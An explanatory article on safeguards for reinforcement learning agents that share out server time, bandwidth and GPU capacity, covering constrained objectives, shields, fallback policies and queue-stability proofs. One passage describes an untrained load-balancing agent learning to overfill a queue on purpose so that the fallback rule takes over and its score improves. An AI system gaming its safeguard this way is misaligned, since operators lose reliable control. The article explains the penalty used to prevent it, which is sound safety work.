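# Safety of reinforcement learning agents that control shared resources

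## How a learned controller shares out a resource and how it can do harm

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent's designers calculate from what happens after each action. Engineers have built agents to divide shared resources, including server time, network bandwidth, cooling, electricity and radio spectrum. Because these resources are limited, what one user gets affects the rest, and a bad decision by the agent can harm people who had no say in it.

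Computer systems have mostly shared out their resources by heuristics, simple rules that engineers write by hand, such as sending each new request to the server with the shortest queue. SIGOPS's *LDOS*, a project for an operating system whose learned policies share out resources, argues for learning because such rules are rigid. They encode assumptions about workloads and hardware that were reasonable when engineers made them but no longer hold. Some machine-learned components already run in production, for tasks including memory allocation, admission to flash caches and the placement of virtual machines, according to *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026). *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) reports that heuristics still control load balancing (spreading requests over several servers) in production.

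### A server with two customers

Consider a server that can process ten requests a second for two customers, A and B. Each second an agent decides how many of the ten slots go to A, and B gets the others. A request that finds no free slot waits in its customer's queue. Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- The *state* s is the information on which the agent acts, here the lengths of the two queues.
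- The *action* a is the agent's decision, here a number of slots for A from 0 to 10.
- The *transition function* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′ after action a in state s. Each queue grows by the requests that arrive and shrinks by the slots its customer received, and chance enters through the arrivals.
- The *reward* r is the number the agent receives after each step. Here it is minus the number of requests still waiting, so short queues earn more than long ones.
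- The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose twelve of A's requests and four of B's are waiting. The agent gives A seven slots and B three, while five new requests arrive from A and four from B. A's queue is now 12 + 5 − 7 = 10 and B's is 4 + 4 − 3 = 5, so the reward is −15. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. If A's traffic surges every morning at nine, a state containing only the queue lengths violates this assumption, so the state has to include the time of day.

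The agent's *policy*, which researchers write as π, is the rule that turns a state into an action. It is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected *return* as large as possible, and the return is the sum of all future rewards, each discounted according to how far off it lies:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of −15, −14 and −13, the first three seconds contribute −15 − 12.6 − 10.53 = −38.13. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, but it also gives distant harm less weight. At γ = 0.9 and one decision a second, a long queue a minute from now counts about 0.2 per cent as much as the same queue now. A controller for a slow process therefore needs a γ much closer to 1.

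### Learning before use and during use

An agent can learn how good an action is only by taking it or from the records of a controller that took it. So it must sometimes try actions whose results are uncertain, which researchers call *exploration*. Exploration in a simulator uses only computing time, but on a live server each trial affects whether real requests get through.

In *offline learning*, the agent finishes training before it takes control, using experience from a simulator or from the records of an earlier controller. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safe learning from records as using a fixed dataset to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays under a threshold. Offline learning does not expose users to the agent's exploration, but it can still produce an unsafe policy. The textbook *Deep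 Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) points out that the agent may overestimate the value of a dangerous action if the records hold few examples of it. In *online learning*, the agent keeps adjusting its policy while it runs the system.

The reason to learn online is *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. An agent trained on the ordinary traffic of A and B has never seen a day when B's traffic doubles. Its network will still output a number of slots, but that number may not be sensible. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (2019), argue that offline training cannot cover every change of workload, and that a policy trained on a broad mixture of workloads will fall short of the best policy for any one of them. Their remedy is to let the agent adapt on the live system, which is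 itself dangerous because the agent has to explore there.

Others draw the opposite lesson and keep the heuristic. *Defining AI-Native Systems* argues that in production a mediocre but robust rule often beats a policy that is excellent on its training distribution and unpredictable elsewhere. Operators of a learned policy also have to keep detecting drift, retraining and checking the result. In addition, engineers worry about the slowest 1% or 0.1% of responses, while the policy is trained to maximize expected return, which is an average.

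### What sharing adds

When an agent divides a resource, its mistakes affect third parties, whereas in much reinforcement learning research they only lower the agent's own score. B's users did not choose the policy, cannot see it, and may notice only that a page has stopped loading.

The mistakes also accumulate. If A sends an average of five requests a second and B sends four, one of the server's ten slots each second is spare. If the agent, while exploring, gives all ten slots to A for half a minute, B's queue grows from nothing to 120 requests. The server then needs two minutes without further mistakes to clear it. If arrivals averaged ten a second, the backlog would remain because there would be no spare slots. Mao and colleagues warn of a queue that the agent can never clear, which can also stop it from learning anything further. Heat builds up in a similar way in a machine hall when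 cooling lags behind. Mistakes in a fishery are even harder to reverse, because today's catch reduces the stock that breeds tomorrow's.

Other users also react to the policy. If it favours the longer queue, A can gain by sending every request twice. B then has a reason to do the same, and the server spends much of its time on duplicates.

### Where failures come from

Exploration on the live system does harm directly, because the agent starves B before it learns to avoid doing so. Unfamiliar conditions also do harm, even when the agent isn't exploring. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces unsafe decisions by learned operating-system policies to incomplete training and to inputs that training never included.

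The reward may measure the wrong thing. In the server example, it depends only on how many requests are waiting, not on whose they are, so sixty waiting requests from B score the same as thirty from each customer. An agent can therefore earn the highest possible return even if B's requests account for nearly all the waiting.

The agent's data may be wrong or late. If queue lengths reach the agent five seconds late, it can send slots to a queue that has already emptied. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) lists unknown delays in sensors and actuators among nine obstacles to practical use. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* predicts that realistic delays will hurt learned controllers more than non-learning ones that read the same measurements.

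Finally, several learners may act at once. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so its problem changes whenever one of them learns. Limits can also apply to the agents' combined behavior. In Bista's example, two drones that are each safe on their own together overload the same link.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

Adding a penalty to the reward is the obvious way to protect B, but it does not rule out long queues. Suppose the agent is trained on r − λc, where λ is a fixed weight and c is 1 in every second in which B's queue exceeds twenty requests and 0 otherwise. A violation is still worthwhile whenever it brings in more than λ of reward elsewhere. In an example from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments, a self-driving car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If trips pay enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even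 after the fines.

It is hard to make an agent safe by raising λ. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) points out that designers have no formula for converting a desired level of safety into the right λ before training. If λ is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The paper also notes that even a λ that leads to a safe policy by the end of training does not limit violations during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty can reduce performance without ruling out violations, which leaves a controller "neither safe nor optimal".

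For some tasks, no weight works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent can solve the task by tossing a coin at every step to choose between its two options, which leads it to spend exactly a third of its time in each place.

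No choice of weights reliably produces that behaviour if the reward is 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed number of points for each step in a region. If one region earns more than the other, the best policy never visits the one that earns less. If both earn the same amount, below 1, the best policy returns to the base every second step, which leaves half the time for two regions that need two thirds. If that amount is above 1, the best policy never leaves a region. If it is exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the reward does not steer training towards the right one.

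*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) explains when this happens in general. A fixed weight can give the right answer if the problem is convex, meaning roughly that the solution halfway between any two others does at least as well as their average. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem. Without convexity, the curve of possible trade-offs between performance and safety can have dents, and no fixed weight reaches a compromise that lies in a dent. The paper also argues that a stated limit is better for accountability, because anyone can see when it changes, whereas lowering λ relaxes the requirement but can pass for ordinary tuning.

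A *constrained Markov decision process* states the limit. It adds to the ordinary process one or more cost functions c₁, …, cₘ, each with a budget dᵢ, and the task is to find the policy π that achieves

maximum E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

Here E is the average over the runs that the policy produces, and each sum covers all time steps t = 0, 1, 2, .... With γ = 0.99 the weights γᵗ add up to 100, so a budget of 1 for B's long queues permits a violation in about one second out of a hundred. But the budget limits only the average over runs, so a policy that serves B perfectly in ninety-nine runs and not at all in the hundredth stays within it. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, which bound the probability of a large total cost, the average cost over the worst runs, or the cost in each state separately.

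Critics object that constraints only shift the problem, because somebody must still write the cost function and may write it badly. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They expect a prohibition, such as one on striking people, to carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. This answer is reasonable, but a policy can still exceed its cost limit while it is learning, and a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues concede.

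### Four places for a safeguard

Because of these gaps, designers change the structure of the controller and its surroundings, not just the reward. A *safeguard* is any component that limits, checks or overrides the learned policy, and it can sit in four places.

A shield is a component that uses a model of the system to rule out unsafe actions. It can do this by restricting the actions the agent is offered. For the server, it might remove every action that leaves B with fewer than two slots and let the agent choose freely among the rest. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe this as one of the positions a shield can take in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

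A shield can also modify the policy's proposed actions before they reach the system. For example, if the agent proposes ten slots for A and none for B, the shield might pass on eight and two instead. When actions are continuous, a safety layer can similarly replace the proposed action with the nearest one that a model predicts will respect the limits. Bista's rule is that the agent must learn from the action the system executed, because otherwise it attributes the results of eight and two to its proposal of ten and none.

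A safeguard on individual actions, or shield, has to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge. The shield therefore has to keep the system out of every state from which disaster can no longer be avoided. This requires a model of the system, which may be coarse but has to be conservative. According to Brorholt and colleagues, a shield applied only after training interferes with decisions the agent learned without it, which can reduce performance.

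The safeguard can instead cover the whole controller. When the state of the system fails a safety condition, a fallback policy, which is a simple and well-understood rule, takes over. On the server, the fallback might serve the longer queue whenever either queue passes fifty requests, and return control once both are short. This safeguard does not require a prediction for each action, but it acts only after trouble has begun, so it suits systems that can recover. Queues can, because a sound rule can drain them as long as the server has spare capacity. Mao and colleagues consider the approach unsuitable for self-driving cars because no fallback for them is certain to be safe.

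Finally, designers can intervene in training itself by replacing the fixed penalty with a constraint. One way is to use a multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the constrained quantity is over its limit and falls when it is under. Constrained training changes what the policy tends to propose, but it doesn't stop a bad proposal from reaching the system. Bista therefore expects the strongest systems in practical use to combine it with a shield at run time and monitoring for drift after deployment.

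## A load balancer that hands control to a simple rule

In 2019 Mao and colleagues added a fallback policy to an agent that learns online while it spreads requests over ten simulated servers. The fallback policy takes over when a queue grows too long and stays in control until all the queues are empty. Mao and colleagues compare this to training wheels, which limit how far a bicycle can lean while its rider is learning.

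### How duplicate requests overload servers

A short request can get stuck behind a long one or land on a slow server. Load balancers therefore often *hedge*. If no answer arrives within a set timeout, the balancer sends a copy of the request to another server that holds the same data, and the user gets whichever answer comes first. This shortens the user's wait, but the copy takes up server time that other requests need.

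The servers in the simulation have processing speeds between 0.15 and 1.05. With an average speed of 0.6, ten servers can do 6 units of work per second. They can easily handle 3.5 units per second from users, but if the balancer sends every request twice, the load becomes 7 and the backlog grows by one unit every second. Hedging can also lead to more hedging, because longer queues make more requests time out, which produces more copies. The simulated balancer does not cancel the leftover copy once an answer has arrived. Cancelling would help, but Mao and colleagues point out that even with cancellation, hedging at high load can make queues grow without bound.

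The best amount of duplication therefore depends on the load. *Optimizing Redundancy Levels in Master-Worker Compute Clusters for Straggler Mitigation* (2019) compares running redundant copies of a task with cancelling a slow task and restarting it. Copies did much better at low and moderate load, but worse once the load passed about 85% of capacity. A timeout that works under light load at night can overwhelm the servers the next morning, which is the argument for letting an agent learn the timeout.

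For each request, Mao's agent observes the length of every queue and which servers already have the request. It then chooses a server and one of seven timeouts. Its reward is minus the time since the last decision multiplied by the number of unfinished requests, copies included. For example, if four requests stay unfinished for 3 milliseconds, the reward is −12. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to minus the total time that requests spend in the system.

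### The safety condition and the fallback policy

The safety condition would ideally test whether requests arrive faster, in the long run, than the servers can process them. The agent cannot observe this directly, so Mao and colleagues use queue length instead and count the system as safe while the longest queue holds fewer than 100 requests. If arrivals exceed capacity for long enough, some queue must pass that limit. The test is coarse because it ignores differences in server speed. The fastest server can be seven times as fast as the slowest, so 99 waiting requests can mean very different delays.

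When a queue reaches 100, the fallback policy sends each new request to the server with the shortest queue and makes no copies. The policy must be able to recover the system from any state the agent leaves it in, but it doesn't need to earn much reward. In the example, the load returns to 3.5 once the copying stops, leaving 2.5 units per second to clear the backlog.

As long as every queue is under 100, the agent can make users wait longer than the simple fallback policy would. The design therefore does not guarantee what Mao and colleagues say it does, that the guarded agent never performs worse than that policy.

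### Why the agent pays for using the fallback policy

Time under the fallback policy carries an extra cost. The agent's task is to

minimise Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) Mᵢ + β Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) Fᵢ,

where tᵢ is the time of decision i, Mᵢ is the number of unfinished requests, and Fᵢ is 1 while the fallback policy is in control and 0 otherwise. Mao and colleagues set β to 500. A second under the fallback policy therefore costs as much as 500 additional requests waiting for that second.

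Long queues already lower the reward, but without the penalty the agent can learn to rely on the fallback policy. Suppose an untrained agent, which acts almost at random, keeps 400 requests waiting on average, while the fallback policy keeps 60. Without the penalty, the agent loses 400 points per second when it is in control and only 60 when the fallback policy is. The quickest way for it to improve its score is to overfill one queue on purpose so that the fallback policy takes over. Training can get stuck there, because small changes to the agent's policy only make the score worse. With the penalty, the agent loses 560 points per second under the fallback policy, so it scores better by learning to manage the queues itself.

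A badly chosen β is less dangerous than a badly chosen weight in an ordinary penalty, because β affects only what the agent learns. The fallback policy takes over at 100 requests whatever β is.

The agent also has to explore again when the traffic changes. Its training includes a bonus for randomness, and the weight of this bonus, called the entropy factor, controls how much the agent explores. If the fallback policy has been inactive for 500,000 actions and violations then begin, each violation raises the factor by 1, up to 10. The factor falls by 0.0001 with every action, so exploration takes about 100,000 actions to fade from its highest level. Mao and colleagues reason that several violations after a long quiet period probably mean the workload has changed. But exploration can also cause violations. They also doubt that their hand-written settings would work in other applications.

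### Does the restriction change the best policy?

A safeguard could protect the system and still steer the agent towards a mediocre policy. Mao and colleagues address this with a theorem about a Markov decision process with an optimal policy π\* and a set B of bad states. They change the process so that an agent that enters B stays there forever and receives a reward of −∞. If π\* never enters B in the original process, it remains the optimal policy in the changed process.

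The proof starts from what Mao and colleagues call doomed states, which are the bad states and all states from which the agent cannot rule out ending up in B, whatever it does. Every doomed state has a value of −∞ in the changed process. Since π\* never visits one, it receives the same reward as before. The change can only lower the value of other policies, so none of them can do better than π\*.

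The premise that π\* never enters a bad state is false for this load balancer. Ten queues that are all under 100 hold at most 990 requests, so if 991 more arrive before any server finishes one, some queue must reach 100 under any policy. The simulation draws arrivals from a Poisson process, a standard model of independent arrivals in which a burst of any size is possible, although large ones are extremely unlikely. Strictly speaking, then, every state is doomed and every policy has a value of −∞, so the policies cannot be ranked by value.

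A weaker argument still applies to the experiments, which use a finite penalty and eventually return control to the agent. If the best policy spends one second in 100,000 under the fallback policy, the penalty adds only 0.005 to the average number of waiting requests, and the agent has almost no reason to depart from the best policy. At one second in a hundred, which is more plausible on a heavily loaded system, the penalty adds 5, and the agent may hedge less than would be best for response times.

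A newer theorem does not need the premise about π\*. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that overrides single actions, much as a shield does. The filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can be kept safe forever. The paper proves that an agent trained and used behind such a filter can reach the best return of any safe policy, without a penalty and even if the unrestricted optimum is unsafe. The proof requires that set to contain at least one state, but with a hard limit of 100 and Poisson arrivals the set is empty, because of the same burst.

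### What happened in the simulation

Mao and colleagues changed the workload three times during a long run, without warning. They first increased the proportion of small requests, then doubled the request rate, and finally shuffled the speeds of the servers. After each change, the learned policy soon drove a queue past 100, and the fallback policy took over. No queue reached 300, and response times stayed below the service-level objective (the promised limit) of 100 milliseconds. The agent then adapted to the new conditions.

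Without the safeguard, an agent at the start of its training collapsed within the first 1% of the run. It made too many copies and assigned requests badly, and the queues grew without bound. Mao and colleagues also expect an unguarded agent to collapse after the workload changes, but they do not show such a run.

The 100-millisecond bound is an observation and does not follow from the theorem. The guarded agent sometimes exceeded it early in training, though only "rarely" according to the appendix. How well the bound holds also depends on spare capacity. Raising the load from 3.5 to 5.5 cuts the capacity left for the backlog from 2.5 units per second to 0.5, so the same backlog takes five times as long to clear.

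Mao and colleagues also compared the agent with the fallback policy and several rules with fixed timeouts and numbers of copies. On the first workload, the agent reduced both the mean and the 90th-percentile response time by 9.8% relative to the best of these rules, and on the third, busier one by 11.5%. When the load was higher, it made fewer copies and waited longer before sending them. No single fixed rule did well on both workloads. These are moderate gains over a small set of alternatives, and all of the results come from simulation.

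Two members of the team returned to the problem in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022), which used a simulated balancer and a day of requests recorded from a company's production cluster. The agent also has less to decide than before, because requests always go to the shortest queue and the agent only sets one hedging timeout for each half-second.

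Their main finding is that a single network that adapts to each new workload forgets the earlier ones, so it has to explore again whenever an old workload returns, giving users worse service while it does. Hamadanian and colleagues instead train a separate policy for each type of traffic and use the arrival rate and request sizes to choose between them. On a slowly changing trace, this improved the 95th-percentile response time by 22% on average over a single network. Both versions had the safeguard, which the team considered essential.

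### Switching when the agent is uncertain

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to switch earlier than a queue limit can, when the policy meets conditions for which its training did not prepare it. They compare three signals:

- *Unfamiliar states.* A novelty detector learns what the training data looked like and flags recent observations that fall outside it.
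- *Disagreement about actions.* Five agents train on the same data from different random starting points. If they recommend different actions, the training data probably did not settle what to do.
- *Disagreement about value.* Five networks learn to predict the future reward of a single agent's policy, again from different starting points. The signal is the spread of their predictions.

One odd measurement should not trigger a switch, so each signal covers a window of recent steps and has to indicate trouble several times in a row. The novelty detector, for instance, needs three consecutive alarms. For the other signals, the designers must also set a disagreement threshold. If it is too low, the system abandons a learned policy that is working well, and if it is too high, the system keeps the policy for too long.

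Rotman and colleagues tested the signals on video streaming. The learned policy, Pensieve, picks the picture quality for each few-second chunk of video. The fallback policy is a simple rule based on how much video the player has stored. The score rises with picture quality and falls with pauses and abrupt changes in quality. They used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four synthetic. Pensieve beat the simple rule whenever training and test conditions matched. In the thirty combinations where they did not match, it usually lost to the rule and sometimes did worse than choosing the quality at random.

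To make the comparison fair, Rotman and colleagues set the signals' thresholds so that all three gave the same performance under familiar conditions. This performance was better than the simple rule's but worse than Pensieve's, so guarding Pensieve reduced performance even when nothing was wrong. Under unfamiliar conditions, all three signals improved on unguarded Pensieve in the worst case, the mean and the median. The novelty detector had the best mean and worst case, while disagreement about value gave the highest peak scores. Disagreement about actions had a lower mean score than random choice. The team suspects this is because agents can learn different but equally good policies and so disagree even on familiar data, which forces the designers to set a threshold that tolerates more disagreement.

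The novelty detector was also the fastest signal to train and run. It trained in under eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight hours for each agent. A decision took 0.5 milliseconds with the detector and 3 to 4 milliseconds with the other signals. This gap makes no difference to a video player that decides every few seconds, but it would matter to a load balancer whose shortest timeout is 5 milliseconds.

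These signals suit a policy that has finished training. An agent that learns on the live system has to visit unfamiliar states, and a novelty detector would keep taking control away just when the agent could learn something. The detector would also miss a policy that handles familiar traffic badly, whereas a queue limit catches bad decisions whatever their cause. The two tests could be used together, with novelty as an early warning and queue length as the backstop.

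Mao and colleagues were wary of using a learned estimate to decide when to switch, because the estimate may be wrong. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, use the learned policy's own value function to determine when the fallback policy takes over. They prove that the combination still reaches its goal if the fallback policy is guaranteed to reach it.

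### Proofs that queues stay bounded

Mao's theorem concerns the best policy and gives no assurance about the queues while the agent is still learning. *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2024) provides an assurance for that period. The paper starts from the problem that distribution shift can reinforce itself. A poor decision lengthens the queues, the longer queues are even less like those the neural network was trained on, and the next decision is worse. Engineers can break this loop in a simulator by resetting the queues, but not on a live network.

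Their controller lets the neural network act only while the total backlog is below a limit. Above it, a rule with proven stability decides. The goal is *strong stability*, which means that the long-run average length of every queue is finite. The proof uses a function Φ, never negative, that grows with the queues and serves as a measure of congestion. If q is the total backlog and R a bounded set of states, the expected change of Φ in one step satisfies

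E[Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) | sₜ] ≤ −(1 + qₜ) + B · 1[sₜ ∈ R],

where the last term is a constant B inside R and 0 outside it. Outside R the stable rule is in control and congestion falls on average, and it falls faster the longer the queues are. Inside R the network may do anything at all, but only a limited number of requests can arrive in one step, so congestion rises by a limited amount. Adding the inequality up over T steps gives an average expected backlog of at most B − 1 + Φ(s₀)/T, which stays finite as T grows.

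The result therefore holds for any neural network, trained or not. But "finite" can still be very long. B grows with the region in which the network may act, and the proof gives no specific bound, such as 100 milliseconds. The proof also assumes that arrivals follow a fixed distribution, whereas Mao's experiments were about changes in the workload.

Wigmore and colleagues estimate the limit from data. They run the stable rule alone and record how Φ changes at each level of backlog. The limit is the level above which the rule reliably reduces congestion. For a wireless network with four users, this was 22 packets with smoothing and 44 without. A limit that is too high is still safe under the theorem, but it slows learning because the agent has a larger region to explore.

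They tested the method on four simulated communication networks. Without a fallback policy, two learning algorithms let the queues grow without bound in all but the smallest network, the only one in which random decisions kept the queues stable. This fits the explanation, since an untrained agent acts almost at random. With the fallback policy, the agents achieved a lower average backlog than the classical rules in all four networks, after about 100,000 steps in the easier ones and 300,000 in the harder ones. They did so without a penalty for triggering the fallback policy, so the problem that Mao and colleagues describe does not affect every learner.

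*On the instability of local learning algorithms* (Ayesta, Foss and colleagues, 2025) gives a related proof that Q-learning, a method that keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, can permanently fail to keep queues stable. If the queues have no maximum length, there is always a longer queue that the agent has never seen, where it can only follow its initial rule. If that rule lets the queues grow, the agent can keep moving into new states and never return to those it has learned about. In the paper's simulated load balancer, Q-learning let the queues grow even though one of the two available actions would have kept them stable if the agent had always chosen it.

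Restricting the policy itself can also help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced *QGym*, a set of test problems for queue control, and found that the standard form of a widely used training algorithm could not stabilise the queues. They then made the policy work-conserving, meaning that no server stands idle while it has work it could do. The modified version beat the classical rules in 77% of the problems. It still struggled in larger and more realistic networks, where a safeguard would protect the most users.

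### Switching back and forth

Mao's design keeps the fallback policy in control until every queue is empty. If control returned to the agent as soon as the longest queue fell to 99, the agent could push it straight back to 100. Under heavy but manageable load, however, ten queues are rarely all empty at once, so the agent may wait a long time to resume learning. Hamadanian and colleagues use a less demanding rule, in which the fallback policy takes over when a queue passes 50 and hands back control once all queues are below 3.

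Besides wasting time, frequent switching between two stable policies can make a system unstable, as an example from Ayesta and colleagues shows. One server handles two queues, each of which receives one job per second. The server completes 1.2 jobs per second while both queues have jobs, but 7 per second when one is empty. (The numbers are chosen to meet the paper's conditions.) A policy that always serves queue 1 first is stable. Queue 1 is empty about a sixth of the time, and the server then works on queue 2 at the fast rate. This is enough to complete about 1.17 queue 2 jobs per second on average, which is more than the one per second that arrives. Always serving queue 2 first works equally well. But a controller that divides its time evenly between the two policies gives each queue only 0.6 jobs per second of service. Both queues then grow and are unlikely to empty, so the server hardly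 ever reaches its fast rate.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Wigmore and colleagues. Their controller mixes policies only while the backlog is below the limit, and a single stable rule decides when the backlog is above it. The danger comes from mixing that continues no matter how long the queues get.

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) treats the timing of switches as part of the design. It covers systems that follow linear equations with unknown coefficients and move between several modes. On entering a mode, the algorithm checks whether it has enough data to certify the learned controller, and it uses a known stable controller if it does not. It also calculates a minimum dwell time that must pass before the next switch.

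Another approach is to avoid abrupt switches. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) gradually blends the learned action with the safe one, whereas a conventional design switches at once when the safety margin falls to a threshold. The proportions have to depend on the danger. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) proves that a blend in fixed proportions cannot guarantee safety for every learned policy unless the learned policy's share is zero. Blending is also harder for a load balancer, because there is no server halfway between server 3 and server 7. The load balancer would have to choose between the two policies at random, and that kind of mixing failed in the example with two queues.

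### Overload that no fallback policy can drain

All these guarantees assume that the servers can handle the load. Wigmore and colleagues consider only networks that some policy can stabilise, and Mao's fallback policy drains the queues only if requests arrive more slowly than the servers can process them. If users send 6.5 units of work per second to servers that can do 6, the backlog grows by half a unit every second, even with no copies. A surge can easily overload the servers in this way. Doubling the request rate, as Mao and colleagues did in their second change, would raise the load in the earlier example from 3.5 to 7.

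The fallback policy then stays in control while the overload lasts, since the queues never empty. The agent learns nothing during this time because its training method has to discard data from decisions it did not make. Sending requests to the shortest queue spreads the delay over all the servers, so every user's wait keeps getting longer.

Only less work or more servers can end such an overload. The balancer could refuse some requests, but a rule for choosing a server does not determine whose requests to refuse. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) offers a partial model from robotics. Its controller simulates several fallback policies a short time ahead, so that it can switch to another when the designated one becomes unsuitable. A load balancer could similarly have a second fallback policy that refuses requests if the queues are still growing after the first has been in control for a set time.

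## Cloud clusters that limit what the learner may decide

A cloud platform that rents out graphics processors (GPUs) can influence how much work users send by setting the price, which a load balancer cannot do. In *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling*, Yan, Yorulmaz and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that controls both the price and the number of active GPUs. Some of its possible decisions create an overload that never ends, so the researchers placed a shield between the agent and the platform.

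### Why some backlogs never shrink

In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the others respond. Here the platform moves first. In each period it posts a price P per unit of work and a target number of GPUs. The tenants, who are the customers sharing the cluster, then decide how much work to submit. Each type of tenant has a number w for how much it values computing and a number δ for how much it minds delay. If the expected delay is D, a tenant submits the amount of work λ that maximises

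w ln(1 + λ) − (P + δD)λ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = w/(P + δD) − 1, and the tenant submits no work if this is negative. A higher price or a longer delay therefore reduces demand. But a tenant that does not mind waiting has δ = 0, so it submits w/P − 1 units however long the queue is.

Suppose S GPUs are active and each completes μ units of work per period. The backlog Q changes according to

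Qₜ₊₁ = max(0, Qₜ + demand − μS),

and the expected delay is roughly Q/(μS). As the backlog grows, the delay-sensitive tenants leave, one type after another. Eventually only the patient tenants remain. Their demand is

Λ₀(P) = Σ ρₖ max(0, wₖ/P − 1),

where the sum covers the types k with δₖ = 0, and ρₖ is the share of all tenants that belong to type k. A very long backlog therefore shrinks exactly when

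Λ₀(P) < μS.

The drainability condition fails when Λ₀(P), the minimum demand at price P, is greater than the service capacity μS. The backlog then keeps growing, even if the queue starts empty. Raising the price lowers demand immediately, but new GPUs add capacity slowly because only a fifth of those on order start up in each period.

### A cluster with four GPUs

The simulated cluster has at most four GPUs, including fractions of one, and each completes 0.8 units per period. The price can range from 1 to 6. Half of the tenants mind delay. Of all tenants, another 30% are patient with w = 12 and 20% are patient with w = 10, so

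Λ₀(P) = 0.3(12/P − 1) + 0.2(10/P − 1) = 5.6/P − 0.5.

With two GPUs, the cluster completes 1.6 units per period. At a price of 2, the patient tenants submit 2.3 units per period, so a long backlog grows by 0.7. At a price of 3, they submit about 1.37 units and the backlog shrinks by 0.23 per period. At that rate, a backlog of 40 units takes about 90 periods to fall to 18.5, the level at which the first delay-sensitive tenants return.

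| Active GPUs | Work completed per period | A long backlog shrinks at prices above | Lowest price with a 5% safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.67 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.31 | 4.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | none allowed | none allowed |

The condition keeps the backlog from growing endlessly but does not guarantee good service. With two GPUs, a price of 3 meets the condition, and the backlog settles at about 7.6 units, which means a delay of about 4.5 periods. This exceeds the 4-period service-level objective of the most impatient tenants.

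The reward also encourages the agent to charge too little. It consists of revenue minus the cost of GPUs, a charge for changing the capacity target and a penalty for late work. The patient tenants pay P × Λ₀(P) = 5.6 − 0.5P per period, so a lower price brings in more money from them. The penalty covers only work from delay-sensitive tenants, who submit none when the backlog is very long, so the penalty is then zero. Suppose the agent has two GPUs and a backlog of 40, and raises the price from 2 to 4. Its revenue falls at once from 4.6 to 3.6 per period. More than thirty periods pass before delay-sensitive tenants start to come back, and an agent that explores at random will seldom hold the higher price for that long.

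### How a shield selects the actions to block

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The specification is a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". The model lists everything the environment might do after each action, but not how likely each outcome is.

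One example is a hot-water tank that must neither overflow at 100 litres nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The agent tries to save energy but does not know in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. It finds all the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. The shield then permits an action only if that action is certain to lead to another of these states. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game has 602 states, and the computation takes less than a second.

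Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. A more precise model rules out more of these environments, so the shield can block fewer actions.

Blocking unsafe actions before the agent chooses leaves it with an ordinary Markov decision process that has fewer actions, so the usual convergence proofs still apply. Correcting unsafe actions after the agent chooses them also works for an already trained policy that cannot take a list of safe actions as input.

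When the shield replaces an action the agent proposed, the agent can either record a penalty for the proposal or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Bista warns against the second method, but Alshiekh and colleagues consider it harmless while the shield is active, because the shield will always replace the unsafe proposal with a safe action. With either method, the agent may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on.

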